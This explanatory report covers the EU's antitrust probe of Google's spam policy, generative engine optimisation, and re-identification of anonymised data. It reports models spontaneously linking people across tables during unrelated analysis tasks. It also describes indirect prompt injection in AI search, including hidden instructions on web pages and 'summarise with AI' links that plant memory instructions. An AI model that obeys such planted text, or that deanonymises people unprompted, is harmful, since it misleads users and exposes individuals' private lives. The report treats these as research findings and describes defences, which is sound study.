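The European Commission opened an investigation into Google on 13 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. Law Society of Ireland's *EU to probe Google policy on news outlets* (2025) explains that the law requires Google to give publishers access to its search engine on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The Commission's monitoring suggested that Google was demoting news sites for carrying content from commercial partners, which the Commission considered a common and legitimate way to make money. A breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Current reported that Google called the investigation "misguided" and "without merit" and said the policy was part of its effort to keep spam out of search results.

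A casino page that ranks highly because it sits on a medical site misleads searchers, even if the arrangement is a normal way for the site to earn money. But the high rank comes from Google's own presumption about domains, and a manual action can overcorrect by pushing the page below where it would rank on its own merits. Publishers also have some reason to be wary of letting Google judge what counts as abuse. In a separate case in July 2026, the Commission found that Google's search engine favoured its parent company's services, including price comparison and flight booking.

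By May 2026 Google had offered to change its site reputation policy, according to a Commission document described in Reuters' *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), published on 28 August, set out the change. Since 30 August, manual actions under the policy have not affected results for searches made from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the affected section of a site as separate from the rest, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. The penalties still apply elsewhere, so the same page can rank differently depending on where the searcher is.

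The European approach resembles ignoring bad links instead of penalizing the site they point to. It removes the borrowed reputation without a further penalty, so an honest publisher caught by mistake loses less, but a dishonest one also risks less and may profit from the host's reputation until Google separates the section. Google still worries that an overly broad reading of the law could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results.

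A Commission spokesman welcomed what he called the repeal of the policy, but Google has kept the policy and changed only its enforcement in Europe. Mint's *Google changes Europe spam policy as EU fine could reach 10%* reports that the Commission will monitor how Google applies the new version. The Commission had aimed to finish its investigation within 12 months but does not appear to have formally closed the case.

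## Writing pages for search systems that answer in prose

Many people now search by asking a question and reading a language model's answer instead of choosing from a list of links. A search engine first finds pages for the model to use alongside its training, so publishers still compete to be found, but they also compete to influence what the model writes.

### How a page gets into an answer

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, describe four steps:

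1. The system rewrites the user's question as search queries.
2. A search engine retrieves candidate pages.
3. A ranking program scores the candidates for relevance and credibility.
4. A language model reads the selected text and writes an answer that cites some of the pages.

A publisher can't control the first step but can guess what people will ask and use the same words. Ordinary search optimisation, including link farms, and posting on sites the system often cites both affect the second step. The page's text affects the last two steps. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Google describes its citations as coming from "top web results", so a page that ranks badly in ordinary search probably has little chance of being cited in an AI Overview. Retrieved pages can also go uncited; Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GEO*, reports that ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of 3,554 pages it had retrieved.

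Publishers want a high position in a list of links, but a written answer has no such list, so *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) measures a page's visibility by its share of the answer's words. Suppose a 100-word answer about kettles has a 30-word sentence that cites only one page and a 20-word sentence that cites that page and another. The page is credited with all 30 words of the first sentence and half of the second, so its share is 40%. A second version gives earlier sentences more weight because people are more likely to read them. The paper introduced the term generative engine optimisation (GEO) for raising this visibility.

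The value of a citation depends on what the publisher sells. A newspaper funded by advertising needs readers to visit its site, but a good summary makes the visit unnecessary for them. A kettle maker gains if the answer recommends its kettle, even if nobody clicks the link. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Mint's *How businesses are manipulating ChatGPT results* cites an estimate that chatbot links sent people to websites more than 230 million times a month by September 2025, three times as often as a year earlier. It also reports that visitors from ChatGPT are more likely to complete a purchase than visitors from Google. Liu and colleagues found firms in English-speaking markets selling help with AI visibility for $29 to $2,500 a month.

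These firms can sell only a better chance of appearing in an answer. Search Engine Journal's *How Much Can We Influence AI Responses?* reports that when someone runs the same prompt five times, only 20% of the brands appear consistently.

### Three practices and a borderline case

Publishers use three practices to get their content into answers. One is to make a page easier to cite, for example by writing more clearly or naming the source of a figure, which may also help human readers. Another is to plant false or self-serving claims for the system to repeat. The third is to add text addressed to the model, such as an instruction to favour one product. Readers have no use for such text, and publishers often hide it from them. Security researchers call this third practice indirect prompt injection, and it works because language models can't reliably tell source material from instructions they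 are meant to follow.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) distinguishes rewriting for legitimate visibility from adversarial text that manipulates the engine. Planted claims are hard to classify as one or the other because the text containing them can look like any other article.

A kettle maker has good reason to publish a list of the ten best kettles with its own at the top. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes a December 2025 study by the marketing firm Ahrefs, in which ChatGPT relied on blogs and online lists about 67% of the time when asked for recommendations. Nearly 80% of the more than 1,000 blog posts ChatGPT cited had been updated that year.

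If the maker really tested ten kettles and its own did best, the list is biased but useful. If it tested none, the comparison is invented, and the list belongs with the planted claims even if every statement about the kettle is true. On the maker's own site, readers can see who wrote the list and discount it. A written answer may recommend the kettle but leave out what readers most need to know, which is that the advice came from its maker.

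Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) found in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* that models favour text that closely matches the user's request. A page claiming to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" may therefore be recommended whether or not the claim is true. Ordinary search optimisation also encourages publishers to match their wording to searches, and the researchers saw no obvious place to draw the line between that and an attack.

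### Does rewriting a page help?

Aggarwal and colleagues tested nine kinds of rewriting on 1,000 queries from a collection of 10,000. For each query they took the top five Google results, had a language model rewrite one of them, and asked GPT-3.5 to write an answer from all five. The table gives the rewritten page's average visibility in the answer, which counts earlier sentences more heavily.

| Rewriting | Visibility |
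|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| Citing sources | 24.6% |
| Adding statistics | 25.2% |
| Adding quotations | 27.2% |

On Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, adding quotations to pages raised their visibility from 24.1 to 29.1. But some of the rewriting looks much like planting claims. In one published example, the rewritten page includes the claim that robots' involvement in work has risen by "a staggering 70%" in a decade. Aggarwal and colleagues say their examples add no substantial new information, but a statistic is new information, and a model told to add one may make it up.

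Later tests were less encouraging for publishers. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar rewriting on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, for both question answering and product recommendations, and measured whether the model cited a page earlier after the rewriting. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey, counts significant gains in only 3 of the 54 combinations of method and subject area, and none in question answering. Moving a page higher among the documents given to the model helped far more than rewriting it.

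The two experiments may disagree partly because they used different measures. A page can supply more of an answer without being cited earlier. Both experiments also kept the set of retrieved pages fixed, a limitation that *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) finds in most research on the subject. This isolates the effect of the text but can't show whether a rewritten page would have been retrieved.

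Feedback makes rewriting more effective, just as it helped spammers find good words. *E-GEO* (2025) tested rewritten product descriptions using over 7,000 shopping queries from Reddit and over 50,000 Amazon listings. Ten of its first fifteen hand-written sets of rewriting instructions had no effect or did harm. A program that revised its instructions using the results of earlier rounds did much better than any of the fifteen.

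### Planting a claim

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily he could get AI systems to repeat a false claim. He posted an article about technology journalists who were good at eating hot dogs on his personal website, which gets little traffic, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) adds that he ranked himself first and wrote the article in 20 minutes. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Gizmodo later found that Google and ChatGPT had stopped naming him, but few false claims get the kind of news coverage that prompted this correction.

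Nobody else had written about this contest, so the systems had nothing to compare the article with. An experiment by Liu and colleagues in April 2026 suggests how much the lack of other sources matters. They wrote 27 articles on three topics and posted them on nine public platforms that AI search systems often cite. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers, called markers, which showed whether an answer had used its content. They then questioned ten systems every day for a week.

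| Topic | Systems that cited an article | Answers citing one | Answers repeating a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing topic | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages count only answers from the day a system first cited an article on that topic onward. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a marker. The opinion articles competed with existing pages by other people, which probably weakened their effect. The product was also invented, so earlier pages about it can't explain its low marker rate, but answers about what to buy also cover rival products.

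Where a publisher posts can matter more than how many articles it posts. In five further comparisons, an article on a frequently cited platform always appeared in answers before a matching article on a rarely cited one. On the most successful of the rarely cited platforms, it took 20 posts to get noticed, while 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citation within a week. Germain's personal site did much better, perhaps because nothing else on the web answered his question. Of the 22 popular platforms the researchers tested, 15 had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting.

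The researchers also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research method. The vendor published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, cited one and repeated its markers. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competition, so it is weak evidence of the usual success rate. Still, a kettle maker that earns $10 on each kettle would recover the $14 with two sales.

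### Instructions meant for the model

Nestaas and colleagues tested hidden instructions to the model on Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search system, and on Perplexity. They put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news on their own website and added the instructions to some of them. When two comparable cameras competed, the one with the instruction was 2.5 times as likely as its rival to be recommended. Bing had always recommended both without the attack, so the advantage came from the rival being recommended less often.

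In another test, invented cameras competed with models from established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% with one, slightly more than the 57.9% for the real cameras. The researchers usually told the systems to search their website, because its pages would have ranked too low for an ordinary search to find. The results therefore show what happens once a page reaches the model, and a real attacker would also have to get the page into the search results.

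An instruction can sit on a different page from the product it promotes. In the researchers' tests on Bing, using one page to promote a news site described on another worked at most 25% of the time, but 80% of the successful answers didn't mention the page with the instruction. Unlike a link farm, such an attack can also suppress competitors directly.

Microsoft (2026) found companies using a related method. Their websites had buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, and the request included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saved that instruction, it could affect later conversations on other subjects. Microsoft calls this poisoning, although it changes the assistant's saved notes about the user rather than the model's training data.

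Microsoft examined 60 days of links in email traffic and counted 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including a security vendor, and some worked in health or finance. Ready-made tools and website plug-ins made the method easy to adopt. The count is good evidence that companies are trying this, but Microsoft doesn't say how many users clicked or how many recommendations changed.

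### When every publisher does it

Suppose two kettle makers can each add hidden instructions to their pages, and an answer may recommend both kettles, one or neither. The table gives invented figures for how often answers recommend the first maker's kettle.

| | Rival is honest | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| First maker is honest | 60% | 20% |
| First maker manipulates | 90% | 35% |

Each maker gets more recommendations by manipulating, whatever the other does, but if both do it, each falls from 60% to 35%. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Nestaas and colleagues found the same pattern with four competing products. However many publishers were already attacking, another could gain by joining them, but all of them got fewer recommendations than if nobody had attacked. Users also lose, since Perplexity, when it ran on Claude 3 Opus, often refused to recommend anything after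 finding several attacks.

Honest rewriting causes a milder version of this problem. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page Google had ranked first lost 30.3% of its visibility and the fifth gained 115.1%. They argue that this could help small publishers who can't attract many links. It would also help a spammer who ranked fifth for lack of good links. As in ordinary search results, one page can gain only at another's expense. Puerto and colleagues found that gains shrank as more publishers adopted a method.

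But this competition doesn't have to hurt users. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports a system that rewrote pages to make them more visible without making the engine less useful, and it outperformed adversarial methods. If that holds on commercial systems, publishers will have less reason to manipulate, although they may all be paying for rewriting that gives none of them an advantage.

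### Defences and their cost to answers

*E-GEO* tested a simple defence in which the model's instructions included a clause flagging questionable content. Overt manipulation then counted against a page, and the automated rewriting moved towards ordinary prose. Such a clause could also penalise a page for a bold but true claim.

Another defence, which Nestaas and colleagues describe but did not test, divides the retrieved pages among separate runs of a model and combines the results, so that no single page has much influence. This suits questions with one correct answer, such as who is president. It is less clear how it would work for a question such as which camera to buy, because the model has to compare the alternatives. A vendor who puts 13 posts on five platforms could also get around the defence by outnumbering the honest pages.

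Filters can look for hidden text and obvious instructions, but an attacker can use visible text or exaggerate. Microsoft says it filters prompts and separates users' instructions from outside content, and that several previously reported methods no longer work on Copilot. It doesn't report how many attacks its filters miss or how many honest requests they block. Refusing to recommend anything, as Claude 3 Opus often did, avoids a manipulated recommendation but leaves the user without an answer.

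Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how much any one website contributes to an answer, and giving less weight to very recent posts by ordinary users. They have not tested either idea, and they warn that the first could harm answers to narrow questions that depend on a few specialised sites. The second would presumably harm answers about the news. Removing planted pages also takes time to work. In one experiment, the researchers deleted all their articles on the eleventh day, and Doubao was still citing the invented concept four days later.

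## Linking anonymised records to named people

An attacker may be able to learn about people without changing anything a system reads. In a linkage attack, they match records without names to a named source using shared attributes, such as birth date, sex and postcode. These attributes often identify one person when combined, though none does so by itself. Researchers call such a combination a quasi-identifier.

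### How a match works

Suppose a hospital publishes three visits for medical researchers to use.

| Visit | Birth date | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 May 1961 | F | 40213 | Depression |
| 2 | 3 September 1958 | M | 40213 | Heart disease |
| 3 | 27 January 1974 | F | 40215 | Broken wrist |

An attacker buys a list of local voters.

| Name | Birth date | Sex | Postcode |
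|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Adler | 12 May 1961 | F | 40213 |
| Paul Norris | 3 September 1958 | M | 40213 |
| James Whitlow | 3 September 1958 | M | 40213 |
| Maria Santos | 8 July 1974 | F | 40215 |

For each visit, the attacker looks for voters with the same three attributes. Only Ruth Adler fits visit 1, so the attacker concludes that she went to hospital with depression. Two men fit visit 2, so the attacker needs another fact to choose between them, such as which one was off work that week. Nobody fits visit 3, because that patient isn't on the list.

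The attack works best when most people are alone in their combination. With 365 days, 80 birth years and 2 sexes, there are 58,400 combinations. In a postcode of 8,000 people, if every combination is equally likely, the chance that none of the other 7,999 residents shares a given person's combination is

(1 − 1/58,400)^7,999 ≈ 0.87

so about 87% of residents are alone in theirs. In a postcode of 30,000 people, the figure is about 60%.

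The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney also estimated 87% for the whole American population. Philippe Golle's 2006 recalculation from census data gave 63%. Real postcodes vary in size, and ages cluster within them. A woman of 97 is usually the only person with her combination of postcode, birth date and sex, but fewer people are unique in a student district, where thousands were born within a few years of each other.

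Publishing less detail makes matching much harder. If the hospital gives only the year of birth, there are 160 combinations of birth year and sex, and on average 50 of the 8,000 residents share each one. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, relies partly on this effect. Its Safe Harbor rule requires publishers to remove 18 categories of identifier, including full birth dates and most postcodes. They can generally keep the birth year, and also the first three digits of the postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. Even in the smallest such area, about 125 people on average share each combination of birth year and sex.

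### Governor Weld's medical record

In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, removed the names from its medical records, gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. The records still contained birth date, sex and postcode. Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, chose the state's governor, William Weld, as her target and bought a copy of the voter roll for Cambridge, where he lived. Black's *Latanya Sweeney Fights for Data Privacy One State at a Time* describes the copy as cheap. Six voters on the roll had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his postcode.

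Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, writes in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012) that the case had a "profound impact" on HIPAA's rules for removing identifiers, but he thinks it proved much less than people assumed. The voter roll listed 54,000 people in a city of nearly 100,000, according to Techdirt's account of his argument, *Protected To Death* (2012). Sweeney therefore could not tell from the roll whether an unregistered man in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date and postcode. Barth-Jones calls the assumption that she could "the myth of the perfect population register", as quoted in IAPP's *Research paper reexamines reidentification* (2012).

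The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how often gaps in a voter roll lead to a wrong match. Suppose a roll misses 46% of residents, as Cambridge's did, and the missing people are like everyone else. In a postcode of 8,000, an average of 0.06 missing people share any given combination, so a single match on the roll is right about 94% of the time. In a postcode of 30,000, it is right about 81% of the time. The true figures should be somewhat higher, because many of the missing people are children, whom the attacker can rule out by birth year. The attacker also can't name anyone who isn't on the roll. Voter rolls usually miss about 30% of the people in their area, according to Praxagora's *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data*.

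Weld was also famous. He had collapsed while giving a graduation speech, and local news reported when and where he was treated. HuffPost's *Death by HIPAA* argues that these reports were enough to identify him without a voter roll, and that the case therefore shows a danger to celebrities, not to ordinary patients.

But ordinary people get into the news too, for instance after a car crash. In 2013 Sweeney took 81 newspaper stories about people who had gone to hospital in Washington State and matched 35 of them to records that the state sold for $50. An employer or a neighbour may know as much about a hospital stay as a newspaper would report. News coverage therefore makes the Weld case weaker evidence about voter rolls, but it is also another source that an attacker can use.

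### Does removing identifiers work?

Most of the famous demonstrations used data that was still very detailed. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues reviewed 14 published attacks in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (2011) and found an average success rate of 26%, but small studies of poorly protected data dominated that average. The only attack on health data anonymised to an accepted standard identified 2 of 15,000 patients, or 0.013%. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to judge how well the standards work.

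In Technology Policy Institute's *Little Risk of Re-Identification through Health Data* (2011), Yakowitz and Barth-Jones maintain that properly anonymised health data pose little risk, and warn that abandoning the legal distinction between personal and anonymised data would be disastrous for medical research. When Sweeney later named volunteers in a public genome project from their birth dates, postcodes and sexes, the Future of Privacy Forum replied in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* that this did not discredit de-identification. The reply is fair in that Safe Harbor would have removed the full birth dates, but it doesn't help people whose records a publisher has released in too much detail.

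Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) answered the objection that a match found in incomplete data may be the wrong person. They built a statistical model that estimates, from only a sample of a population, how likely a match is to be correct. They estimated that an attacker with 15 demographic attributes could correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any data set. An attacker who has enough attributes can therefore be confident in a match without a complete register of the population.

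The attacker still needs a source that lists those 15 attributes next to a name. The two results are compatible because Rocher and colleagues measured how distinctive people are, while the 0.013% measures what somebody achieved with the sources they had. Much of the disagreement is about how much detail remains in the data and how much attackers already know. Attackers' knowledge tends to grow after the publisher has lost control of the records.

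### Hiding people in groups

Sweeney helped develop a defence called k-anonymity, which requires every combination of quasi-identifiers in a data set to occur in at least k records. The publisher achieves this by making attributes coarser or leaving records out. The table below is 3-anonymous, because each combination of birth years, sex and postcode occurs three times.

| Birth years | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
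|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–1964 | F | 4021* | Depression |
| 1955–1964 | F | 4021* | Depression |
| 1955–1964 | F | 4021* | Depression |
| 1955–1964 | M | 4021* | Heart disease |
| 1955–1964 | M | 4021* | Diabetes |
| 1955–1964 | M | 4021* | Broken ankle |

A neighbour who knows Ruth Adler's age and postcode, and that her visit is in the table, can't tell which of the first three records is hers. But all three give the same diagnosis, so the neighbour still learns what it is.

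The publisher can require several different diagnoses in each group, but background knowledge can still narrow them down. Someone who saw Paul Norris walking normally the day after his visit can rule out the broken ankle, which leaves two diagnoses.

The definition does not specify how large k should be. *PrivMeSA* (2026), which tests medical language-model systems, counts patients as re-identifiable if ten or fewer match the details disclosed. It takes this limit from the US Medicare agency, which suppresses any table cell covering fewer than 11 patients. According to *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026), Ontario's privacy commissioner uses a risk threshold of 0.09, or roughly one in 11. These thresholds are judgements about acceptable risk, and an attacker who can combine the released attributes with other facts will have better odds of identifying someone.

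### When anything can identify a person

To make data k-anonymous, a publisher has to decide in advance which attributes an attacker might know. That is possible for a table with four columns, but search histories and film ratings have no short list of such attributes.

In August 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches by 650,000 users, replacing each user's name with a number that linked all of that person's searches. AOL had removed names from the account records but left the names and places in the searches. No single search identified user 4417749, but New York Times reporters traced her by combining several, including searches for landscapers in a small town in Georgia and for several people with the same surname.

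Two months later Netflix published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers, for a contest to improve its recommendations. The data identified subscribers only by an anonymous number and listed the films they had rated, their ratings and the dates. Netflix told contestants that even someone who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find their own record, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data.

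Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, set out to find how much an attacker would need to know. Joining two tables on birth date fails if one digit is wrong, so they used a score that tolerates mistakes. In effect, it compares what the attacker believes about each film i with what a candidate's record contains:

score = the sum over known films of w(i) × [exp(−|rᵢ − rᵢ′| / 1.5) + exp(−|dᵢ − dᵢ′| / 30)]

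w(i) = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated film i)

The attacker believes that the target gave the film rᵢ stars on day dᵢ, and rᵢ′ and dᵢ′ are the rating and day in the candidate's record. A film the candidate never rated adds nothing.

If the rating and the day are both exact, the brackets contain 1 + 1 = 2. If the attacker is off by one star and two weeks, they contain 0.51 + 0.63 = 1.14, so the film still gets more than half its points. If the attacker wrongly lists a film that the target never saw, the true record loses only that film's points. The weight w(i) makes films with few ratings count for more, because far fewer people could match on them by chance. A film rated by 100 subscribers counts 2.5 times as much as one rated by 100,000.

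The method accepts the best candidate only if it beats the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores, and otherwise reports no match. This matters because most Netflix customers weren't in the published sample. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted a target's record and ran the method again, it usually reported that the record was missing.

| What the attacker knows | Records singled out |
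|---|---|
| 8 films, up to 2 of them wrong, with dates within 14 days | 99% |
| 2 films, with dates within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 films outside the 500 most rated, up to 2 of them wrong, without dates | 84% |

In these tests, the attacker's knowledge came from the Netflix records themselves, with errors added. To try the attack with real outside knowledge, Narayanan and Shmatikov used the public ratings of a few dozen people on the film site IMDb, whose terms of use kept the sample small. They found two apparent matches, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidates. For nearly all the other people, the gap was no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers call the result a proof of concept, and it does not estimate how many IMDb users an attacker could find.

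One of the matched people had rated political documentaries and religious films on Netflix but not on IMDb, and from those ratings the researchers could guess at his politics and religion. If he later opens an account under a false name and mentions a few of the same films, an attacker can also use the Netflix record to connect the new account to his real name.

More noise would have made matching harder but also spoiled the data for predicting what people like. The researchers compared two acquaintances' real histories with the published ones and found at most 1 of 306 ratings altered in one and 5 of 229 in the other. Grouping subscribers would not have worked either, because most had nobody else in the data whose list of films was even half the same. Subscribers sued Netflix in December 2009, and the company cancelled a planned second contest the following year.

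### Language models as investigators

Narayanan and Shmatikov's method needed structured data and a scoring rule designed for it. Without those, someone had to read the posts and search for the author. This took hours, which protected most people who wrote under false names.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used a language model with web search to link anonymised records to named people. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, had a model summarise each user's posts, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The model with web search correctly named 226 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per person correctly named.

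The success rate would almost certainly be lower for people who try to stay anonymous. Users who link to their own LinkedIn profiles have little reason to hide where they work or studied, and Lermen and colleagues say these profiles are much easier to identify than most. They also tested the model on 33 redacted interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published. It appeared to identify 9 scientists and probably named 2 others wrongly, but the researchers could judge the matches only by hand.

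For larger searches, they built a cheaper procedure. One model extracts facts from each person's posts, and software turns these into lists of numbers to find similar profiles quickly. A second model picks the best candidate from the top 100, and a third checks the choice and assigns it a confidence level. The attacker then keeps only the answers with the highest confidence. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the procedure found 45.1% of the right accounts, with 99% of its answers correct, while a version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

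The comparison disadvantages the older method, which had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes such as cities and programming languages. Film discussions on Reddit suit it better. The researchers divided each person's posts there between two groups of forums and tried to match the halves. When 99% of answers had to be correct, the language models found 2.8% of people and the older method found none. When one answer in ten could be wrong, the models found only 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both halves, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

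Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix and AOL cases with models from 2025. They gave GPT-5 a few inexact ratings and asked it to find the matching record among 1,000 Netflix subscribers. With two films it succeeded 79.2% of the time, against 56% to 60% for the original method. With eight films both methods were right about 99% of the time. Claude 4.5 succeeded only 53.3% of the time with two films, and searching 1,000 records is far easier than searching the full 480,189. The larger change is that the attack takes less skill, since the models had only a general instruction to compare films, ratings and dates.

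For the AOL case, the researchers chose 40 search histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and excluded those in which users had searched for themselves by name. A model with web access linked 10 of the histories to named people, and the researchers found public evidence supporting each match. They had picked promising histories from about 1.6 million, so the 25% success rate doesn't apply to AOL's users as a whole. The result does show that data AOL released 20 years earlier, and cannot take back, had become easier to attack.

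Models may also link people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave them pairs of small invented tables that shared one person, along with an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the attributes, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. An instruction to protect privacy cut the rates to 7% for Claude 4.5 and zero for GPT-5, but both models then completed fewer of the legitimate tasks.

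Medical notes seem harder to link than forum posts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, used 222,949 notes from a New York hospital after a standard program had removed the identifiers. They trained a small language model to guess six facts about each patient, including sex, borough and type of insurance, from the remaining text. They then searched a database of everyone treated there for patients who matched the guesses, and picked one match at random. Even with this complete database, they found the right patient at most 0.34% of the time, which is 37 times the rate from always guessing the most common answers. A larger model, or one that also used newspapers and social media, might do better.

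*MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) cites an audit of de-identified notes, which estimated that fewer than 0.025% of patients were at risk of being identified. The audit looked for identifiers that the software had missed or disguised badly. A note can pass this audit and still reveal that the patient is pregnant and rides horses. Jiang and colleagues studied this remaining information, and their model guessed a patient's borough slightly better than chance from the diagnosis alone. A publisher can't remove the diagnosis without making the note useless.

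A publisher can run the attack itself before releasing anything. The method in *Conformal Privacy Auditing* has a language model collect clues from each document and rank possible patients. It then produces a shortlist that contains the right patient with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the shortlist has only three names, the publisher can withhold the document or remove more detail. The audit covers only the model and outside sources that the publisher tried, and a later attacker may have better ones. Differential privacy limits what any output can reveal about one person, regardless of what the attacker knows.

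### Would an insurer do it?

In the earlier example, an insurer could pay up to 450 a person for perfect knowledge of its customers' health, while a search costs only a few dollars. But the search is worthwhile only if the insurer is allowed to use what it learns and the information is better than what it can get openly.

American health insurers have little use for re-identified records in setting prices. Since 2014 the Affordable Care Act has let them vary prices for individuals and small employers only by age, area, family size and tobacco use, and they can't turn people away for being ill. Insurers can price a large employer's plan on its past claims, but the plan can't charge one employee more because of that employee's health. Some products outside these rules, such as short-term plans, can still take health into account. An insurer under the rules could try to benefit from adverse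 selection by aiming its advertising at healthy people, but insurers receive payments that rise with their members' illnesses, which weakens that motive.

Life and disability insurers can generally set prices based on an applicant's health or refuse coverage because of it. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information to set prices or decide whom to cover, but it does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. Some states go further. Florida, for example, has barred insurers of all three kinds from using genetic test results in these decisions since 2020.

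In the European Union, an insurer needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process health or genetic data. National laws decide much of what it may do with the data. France bars insurers from using genetic test results. Germany lets a life insurer ask for existing results only if the policy pays more than €300,000 or an annuity of more than €30,000 a year. European law also treats records as personal data if someone could reasonably be expected to identify the people in them, so removing the names from such records doesn't exempt them from these rules. In Britain, re-identifying people without permission from whoever anonymised the records can be a crime.

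Life insurers have the clearest right to use health information and the least need to get it by linking anonymised records. They can ask applicants about their illnesses, require permission to see their medical records, and buy their prescription histories by name. Linkage would add only what an applicant had hidden from all of these sources. It would also have to be accurate, but at the best rate that Jiang and colleagues achieved, an insurer that linked 1,000 hospital notes would attach about three to the right people and 997 to the wrong ones.

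Posts on a patients' forum might be a better target than hospital notes, since they are public and can contain both a diagnosis and details of the writer's life. None of the studies above tested how many of these writers an insurer could match to its applicants.

There is good evidence that insurers buy data about named people. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar of collecting drivers' locations and habits, such as hard braking and late-night driving, without their informed consent. According to the complaint, GM sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices and refuse cover. The reports were already about identified drivers, so nobody had to re-identify them. The settlement barred GM from giving the agencies such data for five years.

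A graduate student, newspaper reporters and academic researchers carried out the attacks described above. Insurers have a plausible motive to re-identify anonymised records, but no attack by one has been demonstrated. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Researchers publish their matches, while an insurer would have every reason to keep quiet, and an applicant who gets a high quote may not be able to tell whether the insurer used a linked hospital record or a prescription history it bought.

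## What a trained model reveals about the people in its data

Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records private because it thinks they are too easy to link to named people. It trains a model on the records of 10,000 patients and puts the model on its website, where visitors enter their age, weight, blood pressure and a few habits to get an estimate of their risk of heart disease. An insurer can use the model as often as it likes. The insurer never sees the records, but the model was trained on them, so its answers may contain information about particular patients.

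### Three attacks and an ordinary prediction

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients of its heart clinic, an insurer that learns an applicant's record was in the data also learns that the applicant went to the clinic.

In model inversion, the attacker works out a hidden attribute of a person from the model's output. Suppose the insurer has seen that the tool gave an applicant a 22% risk, and knows the applicant's age, weight and blood pressure. It enters these details twice and gets 22% for a smoker and 9% for a non-smoker, so the applicant almost certainly smokes.

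Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. It mainly concerns language models, such as a chatbot a hospital trained on doctors' notes.

The calculation about smoking would work just as well on someone who had never been to the hospital, because it relies on a general link between smoking and heart disease and on a score that the applicant let the insurer see. To separate such predictions from leaks, *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld et al., 2026) defines memorization as the causal effect of including a record in the training data. For Ruth Adler, the patient in the earlier linkage example, that effect is whatever would change if the hospital had trained the same tool without her record. If nothing would change, the tool has leaked nothing from her record, even if the insurer guesses correctly that she smokes.

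### From pooled DNA to classifiers

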